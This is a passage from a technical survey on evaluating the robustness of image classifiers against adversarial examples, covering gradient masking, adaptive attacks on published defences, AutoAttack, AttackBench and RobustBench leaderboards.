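An attacker who knows about the rounding can recover the gradient. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) introduces a method for this called Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA). The attacker keeps the rounding when computing the score but ignores it when computing the gradient, since a rounded number is close to the original. In the example, this restores the gradient of about (1.39, −0.46, −0.93), and PGD reaches (0.53, 0.17, 0.77) in two steps, as before. The attacker could also change each number by a full 0.01 and measure how the score changes.

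Coarser rounding does change robustness, but not always for the better. Rounding to one decimal place makes the input (0.50, 0.20, 0.80) truly robust, because no change of up to 0.03 alters the rounded values. The input (0.54, 0.26, 0.86) was robust without rounding, because its score of 0.21 could fall by at most 0.18. With rounding, an attacker can move it to (0.57, 0.23, 0.83), which rounds to (0.6, 0.2, 0.8) and scores −0.15.

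Randomness and very long computations can also mask gradients. If a defence alters each input at random, the gradient changes from run to run, and an attacker who relies on a single run is misled. Attackers usually average the gradient over many runs instead, a method called expectation over transformation. In a very long computation, the gradient may shrink to zero or grow without limit as it passes back to the input. The attacker then has to approximate part of the computation or rewrite it.

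Athalye and colleagues list five results that should make an evaluator suspect masking:

- A single-step attack does better than one with many steps.
- A black-box attack does better than a white-box one.
- Random changes find adversarial examples where the gradient attack finds none.
- A larger budget does not raise the success rate.
- An attack with no limit on the size of the change still fails on some inputs.

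None of these should happen if the white-box attack is working properly. Athalye and colleagues caution that these signs may not reveal every case.

### Two rounds of broken defences

An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the defence it targets. Athalye and colleagues built such attacks for nine defences from the 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations whose papers claimed white-box robustness without a proof. Seven of the nine relied on masked gradients, and the new attacks defeated six of these completely and one partly. The table below shows the accuracy of four of the seven, each under the attack in its original paper and under the adaptive attack. The rows use different datasets and perturbation budgets.

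| Defence | What it does to the image | Reported | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | Replaces each brightness value with a row of ones and zeros | 80% | 30% |
| Input transformations (strongest version) | Rebuilds the image to remove the attacker's changes | Over 60% | 0% |
| PixelDefend | Moves the image towards a more typical one | 46% | 9% |
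| Random resizing and padding | Changes the image's size and position at random | 32.8% | 0% |

Thermometer encoding is a form of rounding. With ten levels, brightnesses of 0.66 and 0.67 both become six ones followed by four zeros. In the original paper, examples transferred from another model lowered accuracy to 67%, while the white-box attack left it at 80%, a sign that the white-box attack was weak. The encoding also made the accompanying adversarial training less effective than adversarial training alone, which kept 47% accuracy at the same budget, because the encoded model had trained against a weak attack and had not learned to resist a stronger one.

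The two methods that did not mask gradients both used adversarial training, and Athalye and colleagues could not lower their reported figures.

Researchers then began to test their own defences with adaptive attacks. The share doing so rose from close to zero in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, checked whether these tests were good enough. They selected 13 defences from three leading machine learning conferences and got past every one. The table shows four of them, tested on CIFAR-10 under the L-infinity norm.

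| Defence | Budget | Reported accuracy | After a better attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-Winners-Take-All with adversarial training | 8/255 | 50.0% | 0.16% |
| Error-correcting codes | 0.031 | 57% | Under 5% |
| Ensemble diversity | 0.01 | 48.4% | 0% |
| Mixup inference | 8/255 | About 57% | 43.9% |

Mixup inference blends each input with other images and averages the model's predictions. It retained 43.9% accuracy under attack, only 1.4 percentage points more than the underlying network achieved without blending. That network had already undergone a form of adversarial training.

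The paper proposing error-correcting codes as a defence reported an impossible result: nearly 40% accuracy at a budget of 0.5, on a scale where brightness runs from 0 to 1. With that budget, an attacker can turn any image into the same uniform grey. The model gives grey a single label, so images from at most one of the ten classes could be classified correctly, and robust accuracy could not exceed about 10%. The paper had cited the accuracy curve containing this result as evidence that the defence did not mask gradients. The error came from a series of operations in the code that made the gradients numerically unstable.

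Ensemble diversity trains several networks to differ in how they rank the wrong classes. The defense did not seem to mask gradients. The original attack ran for only ten steps, which was too few. Tramèr and colleagues improved the attack one change at a time.

| Attack | Accuracy left |
|---|---|
| Original settings | 48% |
| Step size three times as large | 26% |
| 50 steps | 20% |
| 250 steps | 10% |
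| 250 steps, three runs per image | 7% |
| Plus an attack that starts from a misclassified image far away | 5% |
| The added attack repeated on the remaining images | 0% |

All of these techniques were already well known.

Carlini (2020) notes in *Are adversarial example defenses improving?* that only three of the 13 papers had made no adaptive attack, while the others had tried and failed to find a strong one. He gives three reasons: good evaluations are hard, expert reviewers are scarce, and authors have little incentive to break their own work. Each of the three conferences was receiving 50 to 100 papers on defences, so a few were likely to reach reviewers who could not spot a weak test. An author who spends six months on a defence and then breaks it has nothing to publish. Carlini also writes that most of the defences failed as those in 2018 had, by making gradient descent difficult,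 although ensemble diversity shows that a weak attack can mislead an evaluator even when the gradients are sound.

*Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) describes a persistent cycle in which adaptive attacks break new defences. Adversarial training has held up, but it becomes harder to apply as models grow, and its protection does not extend to kinds of input change absent from training.

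### Four attacks with fixed settings

Since many evaluations had failed because of poorly chosen settings, one response was to take the choice away from the evaluator. Croce and Hein (2020) did this with AutoAttack, which they introduced in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks*. It runs four attacks with the same settings on every model:

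- APGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size, with the usual cross-entropy loss
- APGD with a different loss, the difference of logits ratio
- FAB, which looks for the smallest change that causes an error
- Square Attack, which makes random changes and needs no gradient.

An input counts as robust only if all four attacks fail, which makes the test stronger than any single attack. Suppose that, of five images, one attack fools the first and second, and another fools the second and third. Each attack alone leaves 60% robust accuracy, but together they leave 40%.

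The two losses guard against masking caused by scaling up a model's scores. Suppose the designer of the toy model multiplies its score by 1,000. Every input keeps its label, so the model is exactly as easy to fool as before. But the score of 0.15 becomes 150, where the slope of the loss is below 10⁻⁶⁵. 32-bit arithmetic rounds this to zero, so PGD cannot change the input. In a model with several classes, the difference of logits ratio divides the correct class's lead over the highest-scoring wrong class by the gap between the highest and third-highest scores. Multiplying all scores by 1,000 leaves this ratio unchanged.

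### Finding out why an attack failed

AutoAttack reports when its attacks fail on an input, but not why. *Indicators of Attack Failure* (Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues, 2022) presents six checks on an attack's search for adversarial examples, each with a suggested fix.

| Sign | What it suggests | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| The gradient is zero or cannot be computed | A step such as rounding blocks it | Use BPDA |
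| The loss changes by 10% or more, on average, under tiny random changes | Randomness or a very jagged model | Average the gradient over many points |
| The attack found an adversarial example but returned a later, harmless point | A fault in the attack's code | Keep the best point |
| The loss still improved noticeably in the last ten steps | The attack stopped too early | Use more or larger steps |
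| The example fools the attacker's substitute but not the real model | The attack ignores part of the defence | Include that part in the loss |
| The attack fails even with no limit on the change | The search is stuck | Change the loss |

The fault in the third row affected the versions of PGD in the four most widely used Python attack libraries. Each returned the last point of the search even if an earlier point had fooled the model.

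Pintor and colleagues then reran the tests of seven defences, using 100 inputs for each. The table compares robust accuracy under the original attack, AutoAttack's two versions of APGD, and an attack repaired by following the indicators.

| Defence | Original | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, logits ratio | Repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive distillation | 95% | 99% | 0% | 1% |
| k-Winners-Take-All | 67% | 35% | 28% | 9% |
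| Input transformations | 32% | 12% | 12% | 0% |
| Ensemble diversity | 48% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Turning a Weakness into a Strength (one detector) | 77% | 3% | 68% | 1% |
| JPEG compression | 74% | 51% | 70% | 1% |
| Deep neural rejection | 75% | 2% | 20% | 3% |

Defensive distillation produces very large differences between class scores, much like the multiplication by 1,000, and the two losses gave opposite results on this defence. APGD could not run on the JPEG defence, so Pintor and colleagues made adversarial examples for the undefended network and transferred them. The complete AutoAttack also includes FAB and Square Attack, so it might have done better than the attacks in these columns.

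Some of the repaired attacks were still too weak. Against k-Winners-Take-All, Pintor and colleagues averaged the gradient over 2,000 random points, which left 9% accuracy, while Tramèr and colleagues averaged over 20,000 and left at most 0.16%. The indicators correctly showed that the repaired attack could still be improved, but the absence of a warning does not prove that a model is robust.

Pintor and colleagues also ran both versions of APGD on six other published defences. On each one, the attacks failed on some inputs even with no limit on the size of the change. On a model by Stutz and colleagues, they failed on all ten inputs tested without a limit, and the model kept 90% accuracy at a limit of 8/255. When Scionis and colleagues later tested what appears to be the same defence at the 8/255 limit, both the full AutoAttack and their own set of attacks lowered its accuracy to 0%.

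### AttackBench

Papers that propose new attacks also report that their attacks beat earlier ones, but the comparison depends on how much computation each attack receives. Suppose two attacks leave the following robust accuracies on the same model, with computation measured in queries. A query is one forward pass through the model to compute the output or one backward pass to compute the gradient.

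| Attack | 200 queries | 1,000 queries | 2,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 55% | 50% | 49% |
| B | 70% | 52% | 44% |

Attack A uses 2 queries per step and attack B uses 10. If a paper runs both attacks for 100 steps, A makes 200 queries and leaves the model with 55% accuracy, while B makes 1,000 and leaves it with 52%, so B looks stronger. If A runs for 500 steps, it also makes 1,000 queries and leaves the model with 50% accuracy, so A looks stronger. With 2,000 queries each, B looks stronger again.

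*AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony et al., 2024) limits every attack to 2,000 queries per input. Its software counts passes through the model without changing the attack's code. Once an attack reaches the limit, the software returns the correct class and a zero gradient, which stops further progress. It also saves the best adversarial example found, so an attack does not lose credit for returning a worse point.

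AttackBench tested 102 implementations of 20 attacks, taken from six libraries and the original authors' code. A library's version of an attack counts separately for each norm. The targets were five CIFAR-10 models and four ImageNet models. The paper and its website both report 815 experiments in total, but the paper's counts for the two datasets, 510 and 140, add up to 650.

#### The optimality score

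AttackBench compares each attack with the best result that any attack in the collection achieved. For every input, it takes the smallest harmful change found by any of them and draws the resulting curve of robust accuracy against budget. The score of one attack on one model is

optimality = (ρ · ε₀ − A) / (ρ · ε₀ − A*).

Here ρ is the model's clean accuracy, and ε₀ is the budget at which the best curve reaches zero. A is the area under the attack's own curve up to ε₀, and A* is the area under the best curve. An attack scores 0 if it never succeeds, which gives it an area of ρ · ε₀, and 1 if it matches the best result on every input. The final ranking uses each attack's average score over all models.

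For example, a model might classify four inputs correctly, with 1, 2, 3 and 4 as the smallest changes found by any attack. Then ρ is 1, ε₀ is 4 and A* is the average change, 2.5. If one attack needs changes of 2, 2 and 4 for the first three inputs and fails on the last, that input counts as 4. The attack's area is then 3, so its optimality is (4 − 3) / (4 − 2.5), or about 67%.

On CIFAR-10, the best attacks scored 98.4% under the L0 norm, 93.2% under L1, 92.9% under L2 and 97.6% under L-infinity, close to the maximum of 100%. Since none reached 100%, a combination of attacks would find smaller changes than any single attack.

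An attack can have high optimality and still be far from the true worst case, because every attack in the collection may have missed it. On a CIFAR-10 model that used k-Winners-Take-All, the leading L-infinity attack had an optimality of 95.8%, but the plotted curves extend to changes of about 0.35. Tramèr and colleagues had reduced the accuracy of such networks to almost zero with changes of 0.031. The trained networks may differ, but this suggests that every attack in the collection missed much smaller effective changes on some inputs.

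The fixed limit also favours some designs. An attack built for a single budget has to run ten times with different budgets to find the smallest one that works, so each run gets only about 200 queries. A low score therefore doesn't show that the attack is weak at the one budget an evaluator may want to test.

#### The same attack in different libraries

The version of an attack sometimes mattered more than the choice of attack. Cinà and colleagues report an optimality of 90.9% for the original version of APGD under the L1 norm on CIFAR-10, and 26% for the version in ART, a widely used library. ART restarts the search from five random points by default, while the original uses one, so ART's version used up its queries sooner. The gap might shrink with a larger query limit. The 90.9% is also listed in the results table under a variant of APGD made for the L1 norm, so the two versions may differ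 in more than the number of restarts.

On ImageNet, the original APGD code did worse than the AdvLib library's version, scoring 39.1% compared with 97% under the L-infinity norm and 36.2% compared with 95.9% under L2. The original used the cross-entropy loss, while AdvLib used the difference of logits ratio by default. Evaluators therefore can't assume that the inventors' own code is the strongest version, and a paper that says only that it "used APGD" omits information that can decide the result. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) advises practitioners to check an attack's code carefully before relying on it.

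Cinà, Rony and colleagues also count five programming errors and describe three of them:

- The original code of an attack called BB crashes if any starting point fails to fool the model.
- The Torchattacks version of DeepFool can look for a class number that does not exist.
- The Foolbox version of FMN can crash under the L0 norm when it projects a change back into the allowed region.

An evaluator will notice if an attack crashes, but an attack that runs to the end with unsuitable settings still produces a believable number. If those settings weaken the attack, the defence looks more robust than it is.

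### Ensembles of minimum-norm attacks

AttackBench ranks attacks individually. Scionis and colleagues used its optimality score to build combinations of attacks, starting with seven minimum-norm attacks. These look for the smallest change to each input that causes an error, instead of testing one perturbation budget, so a single run gives the whole robustness curve.

To divide up the queries, they used a greedy procedure. At each step, it considers giving one attack more queries and calculates

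(optimality after − optimality before) / queries added.

Suppose 300 more queries for one attack would raise the combined score by 3 points, and 1,000 more for another would raise it by 4. The procedure selects the first because it adds more points per query. It continues until it has allocated 4,000, 8,000 or 12,000 queries per input. An evaluator can start with the 4,000-query set and extend the same run later. The procedure divides the queries very unevenly among attacks. Under the L0 norm, an attack called σ-zero received 8,500 of the 12,000 queries, including restarts and runs aimed at particular classes.

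Scionis and colleagues built these combinations on 17 defended models and tested them on 13 others. The table gives the number of those 13 models on which the 12,000-query set was at least as strong as AutoAttack.

| Norm | Over the whole curve | At AutoAttack's usual budget |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | 13 | 10 |
| L2 | 12 | 13 |
| L-infinity | 10 | 5 |

The advantage was clearest under L2, where one ImageNet model kept 20.3% accuracy against AutoAttack and 15.5% against the new set. Under L-infinity, the norm that evaluators use most, AutoAttack was stronger by an average of 0.2 percentage points at its usual budget. The new sets also cover L0, for which there was no AutoAttack baseline.

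The comparison over the whole curve is less exact because AutoAttack tests one budget at a time. Scionis and colleagues ran it at ten budgets and joined the results with straight lines, an approximation that could account for small differences in optimality. The 12,000-query set also always had more queries than AutoAttack, which averaged between 192 and 7,006 per input at its usual budget, depending on the model and norm. However, the 4,000-query set was already at least as strong as AutoAttack under L2 on all 13 models.

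The new sets give an evaluator a full curve, a choice of computational budget and an estimate of how much stronger the full collection of attacks would be. But all seven attacks use gradients, which Scionis and colleagues acknowledge makes them unreliable on defences that mask gradients. AutoAttack includes the gradient-free Square Attack for such cases. The new sets are therefore best suited to comparing defences whose gradients an evaluator has already checked.

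### What a fixed set of attacks can miss

Once everyone uses the same attacks, designers can overfit to them without meaning to. Suppose a designer tries 20 versions of a defence, each with a true robust accuracy of 45%. A fixed set of attacks misses more adversarial examples in some versions than in others, so the measured figures range from 45% to 50%. The designer publishes the version that scored 50%, although it is no better than the rest. Athalye and colleagues compare an adaptive attack designed after the defence is complete to testing a model on unseen data. A public set of attacks cannot serve as this test if the designer has used it throughout development.

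A new defence may also contain a part that the fixed attacks do not address. *The Odds are Odd*, one of the 13 defences that Tramèr and colleagues tested, adds random noise to an input and rejects the input if the class scores change in an unusual way. The original paper reported that the defence detected 71.4% of attacks. It can detect examples from standard attacks because they tend to either lie very close to the boundary between classes or receive unusually high confidence. Tramèr and colleagues instead chose an ordinary image from another class and altered the input until its class scores matched that image's, even under noise. None of AutoAttack's four attacks is designed to do this. The classifier misclassified every altered input, and the detector caught none of them.

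Automatic warnings help to some extent. AutoAttack now warns users about some problems, such as randomness and zero gradients. RobustBench, the public ranking that uses AutoAttack, flags a model if Square Attack succeeds more often than the gradient attacks. But this flag depends on Square Attack, a black-box search, finding adversarial examples that the gradient attacks missed, which can take many queries.

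Several groups have tried to automate the adaptation. According to Pintor and colleagues, Adaptive AutoAttack tries many combinations of attacks, losses and settings on each defence. It finds somewhat lower accuracies than AutoAttack but needs much more computation. Scionis and colleagues mention two other approaches, one that tunes the settings of AutoAttack's components and one that sets the number of steps for each attack. These methods would probably have caught the ten-step test of ensemble diversity. They are less likely to defeat a new kind of detector, because they choose from a list written in advance, which may not contain the right goal.

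Tramèr and colleagues concluded in 2020 that adaptive attacks cannot be automated. Their case studies support this for fixed procedures, since no single strategy worked on all 13 defences. AI agents that can read a paper, run its code and write a new attack did not exist then, and the conclusion is less secure for them. If an agent's attack failed, the defence might be robust or the attack might have been weak, so the agent's report would need to include what it tried, how many queries it used and whether any of Pintor and colleagues' warning signs remained.

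## Public benchmarks and official standards

A benchmark is a fixed test that many teams run on their own models so that readers can compare the scores. The conditions it must hold fixed depend on its purpose. To identify the most robust finished model, it must test every candidate with the same inputs, perturbation budget, attack and amount of attack computation, however each team trained its model. To identify the best training method, it must also hold training data, model size and training time equal. For example, if method A scores 60% on a large network with millions of extra training images and method B scores 55% on a small network without them, B may still be the better method.

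RobustBench, the public ranking of robust image classifiers, was built for the first question, but readers may mistake its ranking for an answer to the second.

### How RobustBench works

*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) describes the benchmark's design and the earlier attempts that informed it. Two conference challenges in 2017 and 2018 had deadlines, so their results covered only the defences available at the time. The RobustML website collected claims about defences but relied on volunteers to test them, and too few did. DEEPSEC ran many attacks against many defences and averaged the results over the attacks, which overstates robustness because an attacker can choose the most effective one. For example, a model that keeps 90% accuracy against two attacks and 6% against a third averages 62%.

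A model enters the ranking as follows.

1. A team trains a classifier and publishes a paper that describes it. The classifier must have usable gradients, give the same output every time for the same input, and not run an optimisation of its own whenever it classifies something.
2. The team runs RobustBench's code, which for CIFAR-10 tests 10,000 images and saves the clean accuracy and the accuracy under AutoAttack. The team adds the architecture, the use of extra data and the robust accuracy that its paper reported.
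3. The team sends the model's weights to the maintainers, who repeat the evaluation themselves. Without the weights, an entry can appear only temporarily, marked as unverified.
4. Anyone can submit the result of a stronger attack. The site shows both the AutoAttack figure and the lowest accuracy that any attack has achieved, and ranks models by the lower one.

The L-infinity budget is 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (a similar dataset with 100 classes) and 4/255 for ImageNet. CIFAR-10 also has a ranking for an L2 budget of 0.5. Separate rankings cover corruptions that occur without an attacker, such as fog and blur.

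The conditions in the first step exclude defences that round the input, change it at random or clean it up with a search. Croce and colleagues argue that such defences often only mask gradients, and that no standard attack works well on all of them. Excluding them makes the ranking more reliable but leaves those defences unevaluated. The rule on gradients would also exclude every tree ensemble, so a benchmark for loan or malware models couldn't copy the rules unchanged.

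AutoAttack runs four attacks in sequence, applying each only to images on which the earlier ones failed. In the software's guide, Croce and colleagues run the first two on 50 CIFAR-10 images, of which the model classified 46 correctly before the attacks. The first attack fooled the model on 19 of these and the second on 1 of the remaining 27, which left 26 correct, or 52% of the 50. A standard PGD attack from another library had left 58%. Under the complete AutoAttack on the full test set, the same model classified 59.53% correctly. This figure is higher, despite the stronger attack, because the 50 images were harder than average, so a benchmark has to fix the test inputs as well as the attack.

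### The current best scores

In April 2026, RobustBench listed 98 defended models for CIFAR-10 under the L-infinity norm. The table shows the top four and, for comparison, a network that Mądry and colleagues trained in the early days of adversarial training.

| Rank | Network | Synthetic training images | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack | Lowest known |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | WideResNet-94-16 | 300 million | 93.68% | 73.71% | 73.71% |
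| 2 | The same network with MeanSparse | 300 million | 93.60% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| 3 | WideResNet-82-8 | 300 million | 93.11% | 71.59% | 71.59% |
| 4 | RaWideResNet-70-16 | 50 million | 93.27% | 71.07% | 71.07% |
| 79 | WideResNet-34-10 (Mądry and colleagues) | None | 87.14% | 44.04% | 44.04% |

In May 2026, the top ImageNet model in Croce and colleagues' list was MIMIR Swin-L, a large transformer with 78.62% clean accuracy and 59.68% robust accuracy. The next model had 59.56% robust accuracy. That gap of 0.12 percentage points equals six of the 5,000 images used in the guide's ImageNet example. With a different random sample of 5,000 images, each score would typically change by about 0.7 points. Testing both models on the same images cancels part of that error, but a six-image lead is still too small to show which model is more robust.

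Bunzel (2026) notes in *VanillaBench* that the newest model in RobustBench dates from 2024. The benchmark's top scores may therefore be well below what the best current methods could achieve.

The budget isn't uniform either. Seven of the CIFAR-10 entries carry a note that they use 0.031, or about 7.9/255, instead of 8/255. The difference probably has very little effect, but it could change the order of two neighbouring models.

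One entry's score is known much more precisely than the others' scores. Its network was trained to be easy to verify, and a proof guarantees that 32.24% of its answers withstand any change within the budget. AutoAttack failed to break 32.64%, so the true figure is known to within 0.4 points. The network ranks 92nd, with a clean accuracy of only 44.73%.

### When the fixed attack was too weak

Some RobustBench entries add a component to a network that is also ranked by itself. The CIFAR-100 ranking has one such pair, and the CIFAR-10 ranking has three. Comparing the entries in each pair shows what the component contributed.

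| Component | Dataset | Original network | With the component, AutoAttack | With the component, lowest known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse | CIFAR-10, first network | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| MeanSparse | CIFAR-10, second network | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| MeanSparse | CIFAR-100 | 42.66% | 44.78% | 42.25% |
| Neural ODE block | CIFAR-10 | 66.56% | 71.28% | 64.20% |

MeanSparse removes small deviations from the average inside the network, which blocks the gradient for small changes, as rounding does. Its lower figures on CIFAR-10 come from combining AutoAttack's two gradient attacks with BPDA, which also defeats rounding. For the neural ODE block, which replaces part of the network with a differential equation, the lower figure comes from adding examples transferred from the original network.

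In all four cases, AutoAttack showed a gain, but the better attack reduced accuracy below the original network's. The components probably added no robustness.

RobustBench has a warning for such cases, which appears if Square Attack lowers accuracy by more than 0.2 points beyond the gradient attacks. Croce and colleagues introduced it after testing a k-Winners-Take-All network whose paper had reported 52.4% robust accuracy. AutoAttack reduced this to 18.50%, and more than 10 points of the drop came from Square Attack. When they ran Square Attack from 30 starting points instead of one, accuracy fell to 7.40%. The warning appeared for the neural ODE model but not for the MeanSparse models, presumably because Square Attack found little against the latter that the gradient attacks had missed.

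Outside attacks corrected the ranking in each case, so the design worked. But anyone who copies only the AutoAttack column repeats the error. Bunzel ranks models by that column and so names MeanSparse networks as the most robust on all four leaderboards he studied.

### The accuracy given up for robustness

If a paper reports only that a defended model has 84% clean accuracy, readers cannot tell whether the defence lowered accuracy by 2 points or 10. Bunzel compared the clean accuracy of all 186 defended models on four RobustBench leaderboards with that of ordinary models. Because the best ordinary model may have a better architecture or more training data, he also looked up the accuracy of an ordinary network with the same architecture as each defended model. For 94 models he found no published figure and used a similar network instead.

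| Leaderboard | Models | Gap to the best ordinary model | Gap to the same or a similar architecture | Gap to exactly the same architecture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity | 98 | 12.0 points | 7.6 points | 7.9 points (41 models) |
| CIFAR-10, L2 | 20 | 7.7 points | 3.5 points | 4.0 points (9 models) |
| CIFAR-100, L-infinity | 38 | 29.5 points | 17.5 points | 14.0 points (10 models) |
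| ImageNet, L-infinity | 30 | 17.9 points | 8.5 points | 8.5 points (30 models) |

The ImageNet figures are the most trustworthy because they need no substitutes, but the ordinary networks' scores still come from other people's training runs. The choice of run affects the measured accuracy loss from robustness. Bunzel's reference for WideResNet-28-10, a common CIFAR-10 network, is 96.0%, while RobustBench's own ordinarily trained copy scores 94.78%. Using that copy as the reference would make the measured loss 1.2 points smaller for every model of this type.

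The easily verified network with 44.73% clean accuracy had the largest gap, 54.77 points. Two models exceeded their references by 0.4 points each, though the reference for the CIFAR-10 model was only a similar network.

Bunzel reports clean and robust accuracy separately. A buyer who knows how often attacks occur can combine them. On average, defended networks lose 7.6 points of accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 images and reach 53.4% robust accuracy under L-infinity attacks, compared with roughly zero for an ordinary network. If all errors are equally harmful, a defended network does less harm overall only when attackers alter more than about 12% of all inputs. If an error caused by an attacker is 50 times as harmful as an ordinary one, the break-even point drops to about 0.3%. This calculation requires the ordinary network's accuracy.

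### Model size and training data

The RobustBench rankings mix training methods with network sizes and datasets. The entries by Gowal and colleagues separate two of these influences.

| Training | Network | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| With 100 million synthetic images | PreActResNet-18 | 58.50% |
| With 100 million synthetic images | WideResNet-28-10 | 63.38% |
| With 100 million synthetic images | WideResNet-70-16 | 66.10% |
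| An earlier method, no extra images | WideResNet-70-16 | 57.14% |
| The earlier method with extra images | WideResNet-70-16 | 65.87% |

A larger network added 7.6 points with the same method and data, and extra images added 8.7 points with the same method and network. Either gain is enough to move a model dozens of places in the ranking, so a new training method that ranks 20 places above an old one may not be better.

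RobustBench's column for extra data is hard to interpret. It marks the top CIFAR-10 network as using none, although according to a note the network trained on 300 million synthetic images, 6,000 times the size of CIFAR-10's training set. It marks the MeanSparse version of the same network as using extra data.

#### Synthetic images that resemble the test

The top ten CIFAR-10 entries all depend on at least 20 million synthetic images. Pan, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking RobustBench*, found that these images resemble the test images more closely than the original training images do. Robustness improved most on the test images with the closest synthetic counterparts. Training on the most similar 1% of the synthetic images could give about as much robustness as training on all of them. They conclude that the networks have in effect trained on near-duplicates of the test images.

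Some of this has a more favourable explanation. A program that generates hundreds of millions of realistic small photographs will produce some that look like almost any given photograph, including ones it has never seen, and such good coverage is a legitimate way to improve a model. The 1% experiment can't separate the two explanations, because choosing the most similar images requires the test images themselves. Testing on newly collected photographs would be more informative. If the gain from synthetic images were much smaller on those, the current scores would be inflated.

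#### Training methods under equal conditions

Pan and Yao (2026), in *FastAT Benchmark*, compare methods for fast adversarial training, which saves time by creating each training example with a single gradient step or by reusing gradients. They rewrote more than twenty methods in one codebase and used each to train the same small network for 100 passes through the data, with no extra images. They ran each method three times with different random seeds and recorded the training time and memory. The table gives some of their CIFAR-10 results, with the standard deviation over the three runs.

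| Method | Clean accuracy | PGD, 50 steps | AutoAttack | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM-RS-CS | 80.5% | 53.1% | 48.6% ± 0.4 | 30 minutes |
| LIET | 80.7% | 56.0% | 50.0% ± 0.2 | 43 minutes |
| SSAT | 84.8% | 51.5% | 38.3% ± 1.6 | 35 minutes |
| ELLE | 77.8% | 47.2% | 32.5% ± 25.3 | 49 minutes |
| Standard PGD training | 85.4% | 46.3% | 44.3% ± 0.1 | 116 minutes |
| Standard PGD training with weight averaging | 82.4% | 54.2% | 50.5% ± 0.2 | 117 minutes |

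SSAT beats standard PGD training by 5 points under a 50-step PGD attack but loses to it by 6 under AutoAttack. A team that tested only with PGD would have published the wrong ranking. ELLE's large deviation across runs would be consistent with two runs that ended near 47% and one that collapsed to about 3%. Readers can't detect this kind of instability from RobustBench, because each entry is a single trained network and a team would naturally submit one that worked.

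Comparing methods under equal conditions also changes what counts as progress. RobustBench's best network scores over 20 points higher than any in this table, but only because it is far larger and was trained on far more images. On the same small network, the best methods score within about a point of each other and differ mainly in training time.

Pan and Yao conclude that single-step methods can match or surpass multi-step PGD training with much less computation. The evidence that they can match it is strong, but whether they surpass it depends on which version of PGD training is used for comparison. Pan and Yao write that every method used weight averaging, which smooths a network's parameters over the course of training, but their tables list PGD training both with and without it. No single-step method outperformed the averaged version on CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100. On Tiny-ImageNet, a smaller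 version of ImageNet, LIET outperformed it by 0.11 points, which is within the variation between runs.

LIET is also one of Pan and Yao's own methods, so an independent rerun would be valuable, and their public code makes one possible. Because all the methods share the same settings, one that needs a different learning rate or less label smoothing will look worse than it is. Pan and Yao's results are good evidence of how these methods perform on small networks with these settings, but weaker evidence of how they would rank on a network the size of RobustBench's leaders.

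### Attacks outside the tested budget

Both benchmarks limit the attacker to small changes under a norm. *MultiRobustBench* (2023) also varies the kind of change. It tests 16 defended models against nine types of attack, including norm-bounded changes, spatial transformations and changes of colour. Each type is tested at 20 strengths, for 180 attacks in all. Defences had made progress on average over these attacks, but each of the 16 models did worse than random guessing against the attack that was most effective on it.

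An average score is informative for someone who expects a mixture of attacks, but the worst-case score is more relevant against a determined attacker, who will look for the attack that works. The worst-case score depends heavily on the strongest setting tested. An extreme colour change or rotation can defeat almost any model, and at some point it also makes the picture unrecognisable to people. A worst-case score is therefore meaningful only together with the range of strengths that produced it.

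Talluri (2026) also found a large difference when testing leading CIFAR-10 models from RobustBench with *AUTO-ART*, a framework for automated testing. Their average robustness over several kinds of change was 23.5 points higher than their worst-case robustness. Running so many attacks takes a lot of computation, so the framework first screens models with a measure that takes about a thirtieth of the time. The measure's rankings had a Kendall correlation of at least 0.81 with AutoAttack's, so the two ordered up to one pair of models in ten differently. That is accurate enough for deciding what to test first, but not for a published ranking.

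Robustness to small changes doesn't guarantee robustness to harmless ones such as fog. In the RobustBench guide, Croce and colleagues added heavy fog to 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. An ordinary network classified 74.4% of them correctly, while three adversarially trained networks classified 38.8%, 31.1% and 22.0% correctly. Fog is an unfavourable case for adversarially trained networks, though still a relevant one for uses such as road cameras. Averaged over all the corruptions in the benchmark, an ordinary network scored 73.46% and one of the larger adversarially trained networks scored 82.82%.

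### Tabular data, malware, traffic and graphs

TabularBench, a benchmark for models of tabular data, filters out adversarial examples that break the data's feasibility constraints, according to Dyrmishi and colleagues. This keeps impossible records from making a model look less robust than it is.

A filter can't correct an overestimate of robustness. If an attack ignores the constraints, the filter discards nearly everything it produces, and the model appears robust. A tabular benchmark therefore has to specify both the list of rules and an attack that searches among valid records.

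The Android malware competition described in *DeepTrust* set the same limits for every attacker, but its ranking is final after the deadline, so later attacks can't lower a score. Croce and colleagues saw the same weakness in the image challenges of 2017 and 2018.

Croce and colleagues name malware detection as a possible extension of RobustBench, and invite specialists to help because the work requires knowledge of the field. Much of the procedure would carry over, including the submission of weights, the independent rerun and the column for the lowest known score, but the perturbation budget and the attack would have to change. A benchmark for malware or network traffic also has to check that the altered file or connection still works, and one for graphs has to set the edge budget relative to the number of edges a node already has.

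### What official texts fix

None of the official texts mentioned most often in this field sets a minimum score against evasion attacks. The NIST taxonomy (AI 100-2) standardizes only vocabulary, not metrics or thresholds. Shared terms help readers tell whether two papers tested the same thing.

The ISO/IEC 24029 series covers methods for assessing the robustness of neural networks. Its first part gives an overview of these methods, and its second part explains how to use formal methods, which prove properties of a network instead of searching for failures. Both parts let the assessor decide what level of robustness is acceptable. Two companies could follow the series correctly and get figures that aren't comparable, because they chose different properties or budgets.

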